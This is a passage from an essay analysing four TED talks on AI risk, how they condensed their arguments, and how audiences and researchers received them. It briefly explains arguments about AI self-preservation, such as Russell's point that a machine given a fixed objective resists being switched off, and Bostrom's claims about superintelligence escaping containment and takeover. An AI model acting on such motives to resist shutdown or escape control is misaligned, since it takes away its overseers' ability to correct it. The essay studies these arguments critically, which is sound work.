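Most people in Tegmark's poll wanted superintelligence. They agreed most strongly that life should spread into the cosmos, and much less about who should be in charge. He was almost certainly describing the survey that his Future of Life Institute put on its website in August 2017 to accompany *Life 3.0*. It asked whether people wanted superintelligence, who should control it, whether an AI helper should be conscious, and which of the book's 12 futures they preferred. In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) gave the results from the first 14,866 people and invited everyone else to take part. According to the institute, more than 50,000 people had taken the survey by the end of the year.

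The respondents therefore chose themselves, and many probably came because they already liked the book or the subject. If the 14,866 had been a random sample of the public, the margin of error would have been less than one percentage point, but a large number of answers doesn't correct for who chose to give them. For example, if 40 per cent of the public wanted superintelligence, and those people were three times as likely as everyone else to fill in the survey, 67 per cent of respondents would be in favour.

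The question's wording may have contributed to the result. Before saying whether they wanted superintelligence, respondents read that everything we love about civilisation is arguably the product of intelligence, and then that some people worry about losing control. Pollsters who want to describe the public usually weight responses to correct for who answers. GovAI's *Appendix B*, for instance, gives percentages weighted to represent US adults.

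Eight years later, the same organisation, the Future of Life Institute, reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that 64 per cent of 2,000 American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. This is better evidence about the American public than the poll Tegmark cited, though it comes from an organisation that was campaigning for a ban. The two results look very different but don't strictly conflict, because somebody can want superintelligence and also want proof that it is safe.

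### Safety research

The request for more safety research has probably been the speakers' most successful. Tegmark's institute spent $2 million in 2017, most of it on 37 research teams, which published 33 papers that year. The institute wasn't the only funder, but the field was still small next to Harris's comparison, the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion in 1940s money.

The results were mixed by 2026. Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who had attended the Asilomar conference, was more optimistic "by a big margin" because of his own new research, according to Goldman's *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (2026). Other people still have to test that judgement. Tegmark's institute now grades companies on safety, and its highest grade in the summer of 2026 was a C+ for Anthropic, according to TIME's *Max Tegmark* (2026).

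Tegmark has also worked on safety research himself. He wants to train an AI system, extract what it has learned, and put that knowledge into a program that people can check. In the interview *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022; the producer is Keiran Harris, not the TED speaker), he described a program that took an hour to work out from data that planets move in ellipses, which had taken Johannes Kepler four years.

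By 2023 he could demonstrate more of the process. A neural network learned to add numbers from examples, an AI tool turned what the network had learned into an ordinary computer program, and a verification tool proved that the program would add any numbers correctly. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people would only need to trust the checker, even if a superintelligence had written everything else.

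This works for addition because everybody agrees exactly what a correct sum is, but nobody has an exact definition of treating people well. A proof that a machine meets a badly written definition would not prevent King Midas's mistake of asking for the wrong thing. The method looks more promising for narrow guarantees, such as a proof that a program can't open a network connection.

### Autonomous weapons

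The campaign against autonomous weapons reached many people but has not produced a treaty. In 2015 Russell helped organise an open letter against such weapons, which more than 20,000 people signed. In November 2017 he showed diplomats at a United Nations meeting *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute film about cheap drones that hunt people down. It drew about 60 million views within weeks.

Tegmark told Wiblin and Harris that people had called the film unrealistic until they read that what it showed had already happened. He cited a UN report on Turkish-made drones in Libya which, he said, had chosen and killed people on their own. The report describes drones hunting and attacking retreating fighters, but doesn't confirm any deaths. Tegmark and Harris both feared the machines' obedience more. Some soldiers in past wars refused to carry out atrocities, but these machines would be completely loyal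 to whoever owned them.

### The race and the calls to slow it

Little came of the requests to avoid a race. In 2022 Tegmark called the state of AI "the worst-case scenario". He had hoped that powerful AI would be hard to build, leaving time for safety work, and that people would understand how it worked. Instead, a simple recipe with more data and computing power had been enough, many companies were using it, and nobody understood the results well. He feared that these companies would capture their regulators, as he said tobacco and oil companies had.

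In 2023, Tegmark's institute published an open letter asking companies to pause development of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, but they didn't. In October 2025 it published another letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Russell signed both letters.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the evaluators and that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to match the commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat. Evaluators could help with the problem in the race example by giving each company some evidence about whether its rivals were being careful, but they can't do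 much about a company or country that won't let them in.

### What the speakers have said since

Tegmark returned to TED in 2023. According to Video Highlight's *How to Keep AI Under Control*, an automated summary of the talk, he said things had gone even worse than he had expected five years earlier, and he was surprised at how little governments had regulated AI companies. He now wanted to stop the race to superintelligence but not AI in general, since many of its benefits don't require superintelligence. In 2018 he had presented friendly superintelligence as the most attractive outcome, so he had become much more cautious about the goal as well as the speed of development.

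Tegmark also lost faith in voluntary promises. In February 2026, in a statement on an ultimatum from the US Department of War, he said that safety and basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy", and asked lawmakers to act. By August he was more hopeful, and told TIME that American policymaking had shifted more in three months than in the previous ten years.

Bostrom has moved in a different direction. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because superintelligent medicine might postpone ordinary death for a very long time. A person with 40 years left, who would live for 1,000 if everything went well, gains years on average even if the chance of catastrophe is 95 per cent. The acceptable risk is lower if later years count for less than earlier ones, but Bostrom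 still found that high risks were often worth accepting.

The reasoning about delay is similar. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if people launch the machine now, *q* the chance if they wait a year, and *m* a person's chance of dying during that year. If success would bring a very long life, waiting helps that person when

(1 − *m*)(1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*

About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year. If *p* is 20 per cent, a year's delay helps an average person only if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 of a percentage point. Someone with a 5 per cent chance of dying that year benefits only if the risk falls by more than 4 points, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch.

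Delay is most useful when safety work is reducing the risk quickly. Bostrom expected that the best plan in many cases would be to build the system quickly, then pause briefly before releasing it fully. He called this "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in the abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). The plan is consistent with his 2015 remark that people might be able to solve parts of the control problem only once they know how the machine works.

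The bigger change is in whose interests Bostrom counted. He ended his TED talk by imagining people a million years from now who look back and say that getting AI right was the one thing that mattered. The 2026 calculation counts only people alive today. If future generations count too, an avoidable extinction is a far greater loss than a few years' delay, and even a small reduction in risk can justify waiting. In the preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he had left out other important factors. He also appears to have written, in the LessWrong discussion of the paper, that he wouldn't argue that counting only people alive today is the correct viewpoint.

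Readers could easily miss that qualification. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which is trying to build very powerful AI, quoted Bostrom's line that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" in *Import AI 445* (2026). Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as a case for rushing and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he is one of the people whose lives Bostrom's calculation is meant to lengthen, but he worried that the race would kill him before he reached 65.

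## How an 18-minute talk changes an argument

A TED speaker has to drop most of the conditions on an argument. In his 2015 talk, Bostrom had to fit the argument of a long book into fewer than 3,000 words. Critics of TED say that such compression turns arguments into slogans. Quotation can hide conditions too, and anyone who saw only the most quoted line of Bostrom's 2026 paper could easily miss the ones he had put on it.

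### TED's method

TED licenses its name to independent local events, called TEDx. According to TED's *Speaker Guide* for these events, the 18-minute limit works because audiences concentrate well on one subject at a time, in fairly short stretches. The guide says speakers should be able to write their idea in one or two sentences, and should ask themselves whether it is new, interesting, factual and realistic. On stage, they should first make the audience care, then explain the idea and the evidence for it, and finish with how it could affect the people listening.

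TEDx asks speakers to list all their evidence and then remove "everything you possibly can without losing the integrity of your argument", including things they think are important. It recommends that each slide make one point, preferably with a picture, and that citations come after the point or go in the slide's small print. It also asks speakers to address counter-arguments and reasons they might be wrong, and to rehearse in front of people from outside their field.

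Bostrom, Harris, Russell and Tegmark spoke at TED's own conferences, so they may have received different instructions. But Chris Anderson, TED's curator, gave similar advice in his 2016 book on public speaking. He wanted each talk to have a throughline, a single theme that connects all its parts. In an article about the book, Thill repeats one speaker's advice to cut a talk by half and then by half again, which would reduce a 72-minute lecture to 18 minutes.

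In *TED's secret to great public speaking*, Anderson argued that great talks share one ingredient, an idea that the speaker gives to the audience. In a passage reprinted in The Marginalian's *The Magic and Logic of Powerful Public Speaking* (2016), he described this as patterns of information in the speaker's brain somehow reaching the 1,200 brains in the room and staying there for life. He also warned speakers against manipulating people into applause, because inspiration "has to be earned".

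Richard Saul Wurman, who ran TED before Anderson, was blunter about keeping talks short. He sat on stage throughout, and if speakers rambled he stood behind them until they left, according to Oscar Schwartz's 2022 essay in The Drift, *What Was the TED Talk?*

### Complaints about the genre

*How to Give a TED Talk* (VanderMey, 2016) could mention a subgenre of parodies because the style was so familiar by then. Serious criticism had started by August 2012, when Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, reviewed several of TED's short books in *The Naked and the TED* for The New Republic. He described TED's ideal of the "takeaway" as "the shrinkage of thought for people too busy to think". He also complained that TED avoided politics, so its speakers recast political problems as technical ones. For example, they would treat climate change as a problem of making production more efficient,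 when it also calls for a political agreement to limit production.

Benjamin Bratton, a professor of visual arts, criticized the format in *What's Wrong with TED Talks?* (2013), which he delivered on a TEDx stage in San Diego. He had watched an astrophysicist friend give a lucid talk to a possible donor, who turned the friend down because he didn't feel inspired and told him to be more like the journalist Malcolm Gladwell. Bratton objected to hollowing out scientific work "so that it can be swallowed without chewing", and to talks in which the speaker's own story of insight replaces an argument, but he had nothing against scientists explaining their work plainly. In January 2014 he told the San Diego broadcaster KPBS that friends of his had given really great TED talks, but he still thought the format had a toxic effect on public discussion.

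Open Culture's *Benjamin Bratton Explains What's Wrong with TED Talks* (2014), a sceptical reply, points out that the donor's remark had nothing to do with TED and that Bratton had no evidence that scholars choose their projects to suit TED.

Schwartz thinks that TED's main function is to predict the future, in stories that combine something interesting with something inspiring. Since few of the predictions came true, he calls the archive a graveyard of ideas. His first example is the warning about pandemics that Bill Gates gave at the same 2015 conference as Bostrom's talk. Schwartz points out that it didn't change history, because the world was still unprepared for Covid. That is a good reason to doubt the power of talks, but not the warning itself. Schwartz also listed AI with cryptocurrencies and the metaverse among the visions that technology leaders were promoting. AI has advanced much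 further than either since 2022.

None of these critics discussed the four talks. Morozov and Bratton wrote before the talks were given, and Schwartz doesn't name any of the speakers. Kelly, Pinker and Etzioni argued with Bostrom about his book, his survey or superintelligence in general, not about how he changed the argument for the stage. Criticism of the talks as presentations is scarce and mild. Haas, who summarised Bostrom's talk for the Future of Life Institute in May 2015, thought its optimistic ending might not reassure people who had seen how readily humans turn computer code into weapons.

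The general complaints fit these talks unevenly. None of the four speakers built a talk around a personal revelation, which Bratton considered TED's standard device. Harris admitted that he had no solution, though TEDx advises speakers to leave people feeling positive about their idea's chances of success. Morozov's point about politics applies to Bostrom, who presented the danger as a technical problem for researchers to solve in advance and didn't address who would own the machine or how rival governments would react. Harris and Tegmark discussed both arms races and inequality, and Russell said he was looking for help from economists, sociologists and moral philosophers.

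### What happened to Bostrom's survey

TED's *Select your speakers + performers* advises the organisers of local events to check a speaker's credentials, consult an independent professor and ask a journalist to fact-check the work. These checks can catch false statements, but they don't do much to stop listeners from misremembering true ones.

Bostrom spent less than 40 seconds on his survey of AI experts. He defined human-level intelligence, explained that the years marked a 50 per cent chance, gave both medians and added that nobody really knows. Some of the people who condensed this into a sentence got it wrong. Trend Hunter's *Nick Bostrom's Artificial Intelligence Talk on Humanity's Future* (2015), published on 27 April, the day the video appeared on YouTube, presents the dates as Bostrom's own estimate. A month later Haas mentioned the polls but attached the dates to superintelligence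 instead of human-level intelligence. TED's description of the video avoids both mistakes by replacing the dates with "this century".

| Version | What arrives | When | Whose forecast | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey paper | Machines that do most jobs as well as an ordinary person | 2040 for everyone who replied, 2050 for the most cited authors | 170 respondents | An even chance |
| Bostrom on stage | Machines that do almost any job as well as an adult | 2040 or 2050 | Leading experts | An even chance, though "nobody really knows" |
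| TED's description | AI as "smart" as a human being | This century | Unnamed research | It could happen |
| Trend Hunter | AI at human level | By 2040 or 2050 | Bostrom | No probability given |
| Haas | Superintelligence | By 2040 or 2050 | Bostrom, from his polls | No probability given |

Both summaries left out the even chance, turning a forecast that was as likely as not to fail into an unqualified prediction. Bostrom's talk also helps explain Haas's mistake. About two minutes after describing the survey, Bostrom said that AI would pass Ed Witten moments after it reached the level of a village idiot. Anyone who put the two statements together would expect superintelligence by 2040 or 2050 as well. The experts expected a longer gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, but Bostrom left that answer out of his talk.

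Two writers who could replay the video as often as they liked disagreed about what it contained, which should not have happened if Anderson were right that ideas pass intact from one brain to many. Haas did preserve the picture, reproducing word for word the whole passage about the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Humanville Station, but he left out the sentence about nobody really knowing.

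### What Bostrom kept and what he cut

Bostrom hedged on stage more than many people do in print, contrary to Morozov's view that the TED crowd seldom expressed doubt about anything. He said that AI was still nowhere near a human's ability to learn and plan, that scientists *may* awaken its power this century, and that an intelligence explosion *might* follow. A superintelligence would get what it wants "at least in some scenarios". He called his scenarios of electrodes in people's faces and a planet turned into a computer "cartoon examples". He was only "fairly" optimistic and accepted that parts of the control problem might have to wait until somebody knows the machine's design.

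Bostrom became less cautious when he discussed containment. He first said that people shouldn't be confident of keeping a superintelligence locked up. A minute or so later he said that it would get out sooner or later, and he corrected himself mid-sentence from "if" it escapes to "when". Software bugs and gullible employees are good reasons for the first claim. The second also requires that people keep such a machine running for long enough, and that it has some reason to leave.

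TED's description makes another claim sound more certain. Bostrom had said that AI was likely to rush past the human level. In the description, he says that it "will overtake us".

The biggest cut was his reasoning about speed. His book *Superintelligence* has a chapter on how long a machine might take to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He distinguished a slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries, from a moderate one of months or years and a fast one of days or less. He summed up what decides between them in a formula:

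rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve further. Once the machine does most of the work on itself, optimisation power grows along with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, the machine improves exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence, the two cancel out and the machine improves at a constant rate. Kurzweil's remark to Kelly that each new level takes exponentially more effort is a claim about recalcitrance.

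In the talk, Bostrom reduces the book's argument about how quickly machines could surpass people to the image of a train that doesn't stop at the station. Readers of the book can see which quantity the argument depends on and disagree with him about its size, which nobody has measured. His comparison of transistors and neurons gives listeners a reason to think that machines could go far beyond people, but they have only the train to explain how quickly that would happen. The talk also describes just one superintelligent machine, whereas the book has a chapter on what might happen if several competed.

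Some of the smaller omissions may follow TED's advice about citations. Bostrom repeated I. J. Good's line about the last invention without mentioning Good, and Tegmark didn't name Moravec or say which surveys he meant. These names may have been on their slides, which the transcripts don't include. But anyone checking Tegmark's claim that most AI researchers expect AGI within decades has to guess where it came from.

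### TED's description of Russell's talk

TED's editors also summed up each talk in a few sentences for the website. They began the summary of Russell's talk with the question of how people can use superintelligent AI "while also preventing the catastrophe of robotic takeover", then wrote of moving closer to "all-knowing machines".

Russell did expect machines to read everything that people have ever written. But his proposal depends on a machine that doesn't know what people want and therefore lets them switch it off. An all-knowing machine would have nothing to learn from a person reaching for the switch. The editors mentioned his "robots with uncertainty" in the same sentence as the all-knowing machines, so a reader could get the right idea only by noticing that the two descriptions contradict each other.

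"Robotic takeover" is less unfair, because Russell's gorillas have lost control of their future to another species. But "takeover" suggests robots that want power, and the most violent robot in his talk tasers the customers in a coffee shop because they might get in the way of its errand. In 2015 Bostrom asked his audience to stop thinking about AI in terms of Hollywood scenarios, and showed them the sort of picture that newspapers always print with articles on the subject. Two years later TED was still advertising the subject in much the same way.

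The description ends with robots that solve problems using "common sense, altruism and other human values". That is nearly the reverse of what Russell said. By values he meant people's preferences, not anything "touchy-feely", and by altruism he meant serving those preferences.

### Lines to remember

TED's editors weren't responsible for every slogan. Russell himself told his audience to repeat "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" three times a day. He called it "the high-value takeaway from this talk", using the word that Morozov had mocked.

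The line holds up well because it contains a reason. Someone who remembered only that line could work out that a machine with almost any other task would also have a motive to stay switched on.

The coffee example leaves out the condition that makes its conclusion follow. Russell said that the failure comes from giving the machine a "concrete, definite objective", and he spent the rest of the talk on machines without one. A listener who remembers only the coffee may believe that every intelligent machine will fight to stay on, when Russell wanted to explain how to build one that wouldn't. His theorem was even harder to shorten. He told the audience that he could prove it "with suitable use of Greek symbols", but never mentioned that it assumes one person who always judges correctly.

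Russell's line about the coffee contains an argument that other people can check. Bostrom's line about Humanville Station is just as memorable, but it gives no reason why the train won't stop, so people who repeat it pass on only his opinion. The King Midas story is in between, because it shows how a wish can go wrong but many people take it as a lesson about greed. Bostrom had to tell his audience that he meant it as more than that.

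Russell was also good at naming ideas. In about two minutes he introduced the gorilla problem, the King Midas problem and the value alignment problem. Names like these make an idea easy to look up and discuss, and at least one later writer, Campanella, opened an essay with the gorillas. But the name "the gorilla problem" doesn't describe the problem, so it is useful only to people who have already heard the explanation.

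His last sentence before the applause, a hope that in the process "we will learn to be better people", was the weakest. He gave little support for it beyond a remark that a robot might help people resist some of their own motives. But the line matches Anderson's account of inspiration in his book, as The Marginalian quotes it: "You want to go out and be a better person."

### The case for short talks

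Morozov, the harshest of the critics, had spoken at a TED conference in Oxford in 2009. He admitted in The New Republic that speaking there had helped him reach a much wider audience and that he was still grateful. Bratton gave his attack on TED as a TEDx talk, and it spread online like other talks of its kind. One viewer, quoted in The Drift, called it by far the most interesting thing they had heard on TED.

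Reaching a wide audience is only worthwhile if the argument arrives intact, and the evidence on this is better than the story of the survey suggests. Trend Hunter, a consumer trends website that was promoting keynote speakers, gets the source of the dates wrong in its summary of Bostrom. But the same three-paragraph summary explains that an objective has to include everything people care about, that people shouldn't be confident of controlling a superintelligence, and that the proposed answer is an AI that learns what people value and acts in ways they would approve of. It also includes his warning that this won't happen automatically. The summary gives a fair outline of the book's main argument to readers who mostly wouldn't have read the book.

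The two summaries of Bostrom's talk left out different details of the survey, and at least one kept the reasoning. This lends some support to TED's method, because a chain of reasons is easier to retell than a median. Two summaries can't show what most viewers remembered, especially since both writers presumably paid closer attention than a casual viewer.

Speaking on a TED stage also makes people look like experts. After Schwartz gave a TEDx talk in Sydney about poetry written by computers, a Swiss university invited him to a conference as an expert on "creative A.I." He told the university he wasn't one, but it didn't care. Harris was the most likely of the four speakers to benefit from this effect, because he had never worked in AI.

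An 18-minute talk usually leaves no time for anyone to object. The only questions in the four videos are the two that Anderson asked Russell. The second, about a hard-wired rule to obey the off switch, brought out a disagreement that researchers were still writing papers about years later. Anderson told the audience there was time for the exchange because the crew was setting up for the next speaker.

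## How many people watched, and what the counts measure

Most people who have watched the four talks saw them as videos. TED shows a running total beside each video, once labelled "views" and now labelled "plays". The total counts plays rather than people, so someone who watches a talk twice can add two, and a teacher who shows it to a class of 30 adds one.

The table gives view counts for the talks by Harris, Bostrom, Russell and Tegmark from a transcript site that copies TED's totals and was last updated in January 2020. For Harris and Tegmark, it also gives later counts from copies of TED's own pages.

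| Speaker | Video went online | TED's total, January 2020 | Average per month until then | Later total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | September 2016 | 5,024,015 | About 127,000 | 6,197,515 (10 May 2024) |
| Bostrom | April 2015 | 4,632,705 | About 82,000 | – |
| Russell | May 2017 | 1,465,832 | About 46,000 | – |
| Tegmark | June 2018 | 1,409,007 | About 74,000 | 1,663,696 (16 June 2026) |

The four totals for January 2020 add up to about 12.5 million plays, and Harris and Bostrom account for 77 per cent of them. Russell explained his remedy in more detail than anyone else but had fewer than a third as many plays as Harris, who said he had no remedy. Viewers therefore started a talk about the danger far more often than one about a specific way to avoid it. The totals don't show why, but Harris was already famous for his books and podcast, which may have mattered more than anything he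 said on stage.

The monthly averages favour the newer talks, because a video tends to get most of its plays soon after it appears. Tegmark's average is higher than Russell's partly because his talk had been online for only 19 months.

All four talks drew at least about as many views as a typical TED talk. BigML's *Predicting TED Talks Popularity* (2017) describes a public dataset of 2,550 talks in which the median talk had about a million views and the most popular had over 47 million. By 2020, Harris's and Bostrom's talks had about five times that median, while Russell's and Tegmark's were a little above it. The median had probably risen by then, so Russell's and Tegmark's talks may have been about average.

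None of the four talks was among TED's great successes. Wendy Suzuki's talk on exercise and the brain appeared in February 2018 and had nearly 2.4 million views by the end of April. Tegmark's talk went online about four months after hers and still hadn't reached that figure eight years later. Even *Lies, damned lies and statistics (about TEDTalks)* (Wernicke, 2010), a comic analysis of TED's own ratings, had 2.65 million views in April 2024, about a million more than Tegmark's talk had two years later.

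### What counts as a play

TED's totals have included views on other platforms as well as its own website. *The 20 most-watched TED Talks to date* (Torgovnick, 2013) listed the sources of the November 2012 totals as TED.com, YouTube, iTunes, embedded videos, downloads, Hulu "and more". TED (2013) gave the same list that December. If TED still counts this way, its figure already includes YouTube views, and adding YouTube's own number would count them twice.

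Harris's figures are consistent with this but don't confirm it. A copy of a page on Glasp, a site that summarises videos, shows Harris's talk with 3.7 million views on YouTube in June 2026. TED's total of 6.2 million is higher, as it must be if it includes YouTube views, but it could also be higher if TED had stopped including them.

If TED's count includes YouTube plays, they made up as much as about 60 per cent of Harris's total. That would be a much larger share than in 2011, when YouTube supplied 70 million of TED's 500 million views, or 14 per cent, according to Tubefilter's *TED Talks Gets 500 Million Views in 5 Years* (2011).

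TED changed the label on its counts between May 2024, when Harris's was still labelled "views", and June 2026, when Tegmark's was labelled "plays". The change may have come by June 2025, when TED was calling its list of favourites the "most played talks of all time". The new label may reflect a new way of counting, so comparing Tegmark's two totals is less reliable than comparing Harris's.

YouTube has changed what counts as a view. From 24 August 2026, a view counts from the first frame, even if the video starts by itself on the home page or because someone's cursor passes over it (YouTube, 2026). YouTube now calls the older measure an "engaged view", which requires a click or watching past the first few seconds. Harris's 3.7 million dates from before the change, so it isn't comparable with later totals. TED's totals may jump too if they include YouTube views.

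The older measure was also vague. YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted* says that the company checks its counts by algorithm and may discard low-quality playbacks. But according to Tubefilter (2026), YouTube never said how long someone had to watch a long video for the view to count. Tubefilter repeats a rumour that it was around 30 seconds.

Thirty seconds is about 3 per cent of Harris's talk. According to the timed transcript, a viewer who left at that point would have heard him promise to describe a scenario that was both terrifying and likely. He first mentions artificial intelligence ten seconds later. He reaches the ant comparison after about three and a half minutes and his three assumptions after more than four. He doesn't say that he has no solution, or ask for a Manhattan Project, until the last minute and a half. Viewers who left early therefore heard more about the threat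 than about what to do, and the total doesn't show how many of them there were.

### Before and after ChatGPT

The view totals for Harris's and Tegmark's talks show little sign that people returned to them in large numbers after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, even though public interest in AI then rose greatly.

By January 2020, Harris's talk had 81 per cent of the plays it would have by May 2024. The remaining 1.17 million came over more than four years, at about 23,000 a month, compared with 127,000 a month before. At most 19 per cent of the total can therefore date from after ChatGPT's release, or about 6 per cent if plays came at a steady rate after January 2020.

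Tegmark's case is more striking because the second count for his talk is from June 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The talk had reached 85 per cent of that total by January 2020 and has averaged about 3,300 plays a month since then. So at most 15 per cent of its plays came after ChatGPT's release, unless TED's switch to "plays" also removed some earlier views from the total.

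The transcript site may have copied TED's totals some time before its last update. If so, the early averages in the table are too low, the later ones are too high, and the real decline was steeper.

Old TED talks don't always fade like this. Ken Robinson's 2006 talk on schools and creativity had 14.9 million views in November 2012 and 50.9 million by April 2018, so it gained far more in those five and a half years than in the six years before. People who became curious about AI in 2023 had many newer videos to choose from, including Tegmark's second TED talk, so they may not have needed the old one.

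Most plays of Harris's and Tegmark's talks came from people who had never used anything like ChatGPT. Their evidence for a general-purpose machine was programs that played Go and Atari games, so they had to take the idea largely on trust. People who watch now can compare the argument with a system on their own phones, so the same talk might persuade them to a very different degree.

### Ratings and comments

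TED used to let viewers rate a talk by choosing from 14 words, including "inspiring", "persuasive", "long-winded" and "unconvincing". The Statistical Society of Canada describes the public dataset as running to 21 September 2017, which is late enough to include the talks by Bostrom, Harris and Russell but not Tegmark's.

Miller (2018) collected the data again in April 2018 to find the most persuasive TED talk. He found that "persuasive" was a fairly uncommon rating and that viewers chose "inspiring" more than twice as often. He then ranked the talks in three ways, and each produced a different winner:

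- Robinson's talk on schools had the most "persuasive" ratings in total.
- A talk by Dan Gross on gun violence had the most for each view.
- Suzuki's talk on exercise had the most for each day online.

Bostrom, Harris and Russell appear in none of the three top tens. Their absence from the first list is no surprise, since it favours talks with tens of millions of views. The second list corrects for popularity and consists largely of talks that argue a case, as Bostrom's and Harris's do, on subjects such as foreign aid, climate change and copyright law, so their absence from it is more interesting. But there were more than 2,500 talks, and one could rank twentieth, an excellent result, and still miss the top ten.

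One talk about harm from AI, Zeynep Tufekci's *We're building a dystopia just to make people click on ads* (2017), did make a list, coming tenth for "persuasive" ratings per day. Her warning was about companies that already use AI to influence what people buy and how they vote, and it may be easier to believe than a warning about machines nobody has built. Being recent also helped her talk, as Miller noted it had helped the winner on that list.

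A more basic weakness of the ratings is that very few viewers gave them. Some 2,400 talks had received about 5.9 million ratings, or roughly 2,500 each, while the median talk had about a million views. People who disliked a talk had probably closed it without rating it. Miller found that viewers seldom gave negative ratings, so a low number of "unconvincing" votes wouldn't show that a talk had convinced people. Someone who already agreed with Harris could also call him persuasive without having changed their mind.

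Comments reveal more about what viewers thought, but they come from an even narrower group. A copy of the YouTube page for Bostrom's talk has about twenty comments. Several commenters are frightened, and one wonders why everyone else is so calm. Another jokes that Microsoft should build the AI so that it crashes before it becomes too powerful. Another says the talk has "aged particularly well" and blames corporate rivalry for the lack of caution since.

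Two of the comments make serious objections to Bostrom's remedy. One viewer points out that people can't agree on what their values are, let alone teach them to a machine. Another thinks the main human value is control over other humans, and sarcastically suggests teaching machines that. Russell discussed both difficulties in his talk, two years after Bostrom's. So at least some viewers had followed the argument closely enough to find its weak points.

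None of the twenty commenters says that Bostrom changed their mind. This is weak evidence either way, because people rarely announce a change of mind and YouTube tends to put popular comments at the top.

### Whether anybody changed their mind

Plays, ratings and comments can't show how the four talks affected opinion, and neither can the polls. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed American adults in 2025, they had already seen ChatGPT and years of news coverage, and no poll can separate the influence of a 2016 video from the influence of those.

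An experiment could measure how a talk affects its viewers. Researchers would show Harris's talk to one randomly chosen group and an unrelated talk of the same length to another, then ask both groups the same questions. Random choice matters because people who click on a video about AI risk are already interested in it, a problem Tegmark's poll also had. The researchers should ask again some months later, since a strong impression may not last.

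Researchers running such an experiment would need to ask viewers about their feelings and actions as well as their beliefs. Harris told his audience that people, including himself, seem unable to respond emotionally to the danger of AI. A viewer could accept all three of his assumptions, enjoy the talk and never think about the subject again. Researchers who asked only "Do you think AI could be dangerous?" would count that viewer as a success.

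It would also show whether Harris's talk, which had 3.4 times as many plays as Russell's in January 2020, persuaded more people. If every play had been a different viewer, and Russell's talk had changed the minds of 7 per cent of its viewers and Harris's 2 per cent, each talk would have persuaded about 100,000 people.

Audience size may be the wrong test of Bostrom's talk. He wanted researchers to start work early, and a few hundred of them could have made a large difference. Scientific American's *The Impact of TED Talks* reports that academics who study TED warn that little is known about who watches the videos. When Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, they wrote to 1,634 people. If all of them had watched Bostrom's talk, they would have added less than 0.04 per cent to its view count.

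## How researchers and sceptics responded

Bostrom wanted researchers to start work on the control problem, but the organisations that promoted his talk had already started. The Future of Humanity Institute, which he led, posted a notice of the talk. CSER, the Cambridge centre he advised, also posted a notice, which quoted the passage about Humanville Station and then a more hopeful one about machines that learn what people value. CSER later promoted the talk by Tegmark, another of its advisers, and complained that very few scientists discussed what will happen "once machines outsmart us at all tasks".

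Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, announced his talk in *Stuart Russell at TED 2017* (2017). The announcement matches TED's description of the video, including the phrase "all-knowing machines", except in its opening question. TED mentions "robotic takeover", while the centre asks how to ensure that superhuman systems "are not used in ways we'd regret". The centre's wording is calmer, but it places the danger in the people who use the machines, whereas Russell was mainly worried about machines whose makers meant well.

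All these notices came from people with ties to the speakers, so they are publicity rather than independent endorsement. Payne, who had no such ties, shared Harris's video on the robotics site Robohub and called it "a thoughtful, long-term view" (*Sam Harris*, 2016).

Journalists were interested too, though often more in the subject than in the arguments. Axios' *Man vs. machine takes TED stage* (2017) covers the opening night of the conference at which Russell spoke, but doesn't mention him. It describes a dancer performing with a robot and Anderson asking whether robots would dance with people or "simply throw us off the stage". It also quotes the chess champion Garry Kasparov and reviews a *Ghostbusters* virtual reality game. NPR (2017) gave Harris a segment of *TED Radio Hour*, a programme built around TED talks.

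Bostrom received closer scrutiny. The *Financial Times* article *Artificial intelligence* (2016) mentions his reputation as "an AI doomster" and notes that he began the interview by stressing how much good AI could do. Experts told the newspaper that he was being alarmist, and one of his Oxford colleagues ranked the threat outside his own top ten.

### The reception among AI researchers

In February 2016 Bostrom presented his ideas at the annual conference of the AAAI, the professional association whose Fellows Etzioni polled a few weeks later. Vincent Conitzer, a professor at Duke University, said there was nothing wrong with a "breath of fresh air". Many others thought the danger too remote to matter yet, and several asked Bostrom why he didn't concentrate on a future in which people and machines live side by side. Etzioni tweeted, "We run code while Bostrom runs arguments." Bostrom said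 afterwards that he was surprised by how well people had received him.

*The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015), includes harsher remarks. Etzioni spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", Asimov's phrase for the fear that our creations will turn on us. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier said the debate was "not an honest conversation", because he thought people were really arguing about religion.

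Remarks like these show that some researchers were scornful, but not how many. The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues is a better guide to researchers' views. Most respondents took Russell's argument seriously but saw no urgent need to act on it.

### The answers on TED's own stages

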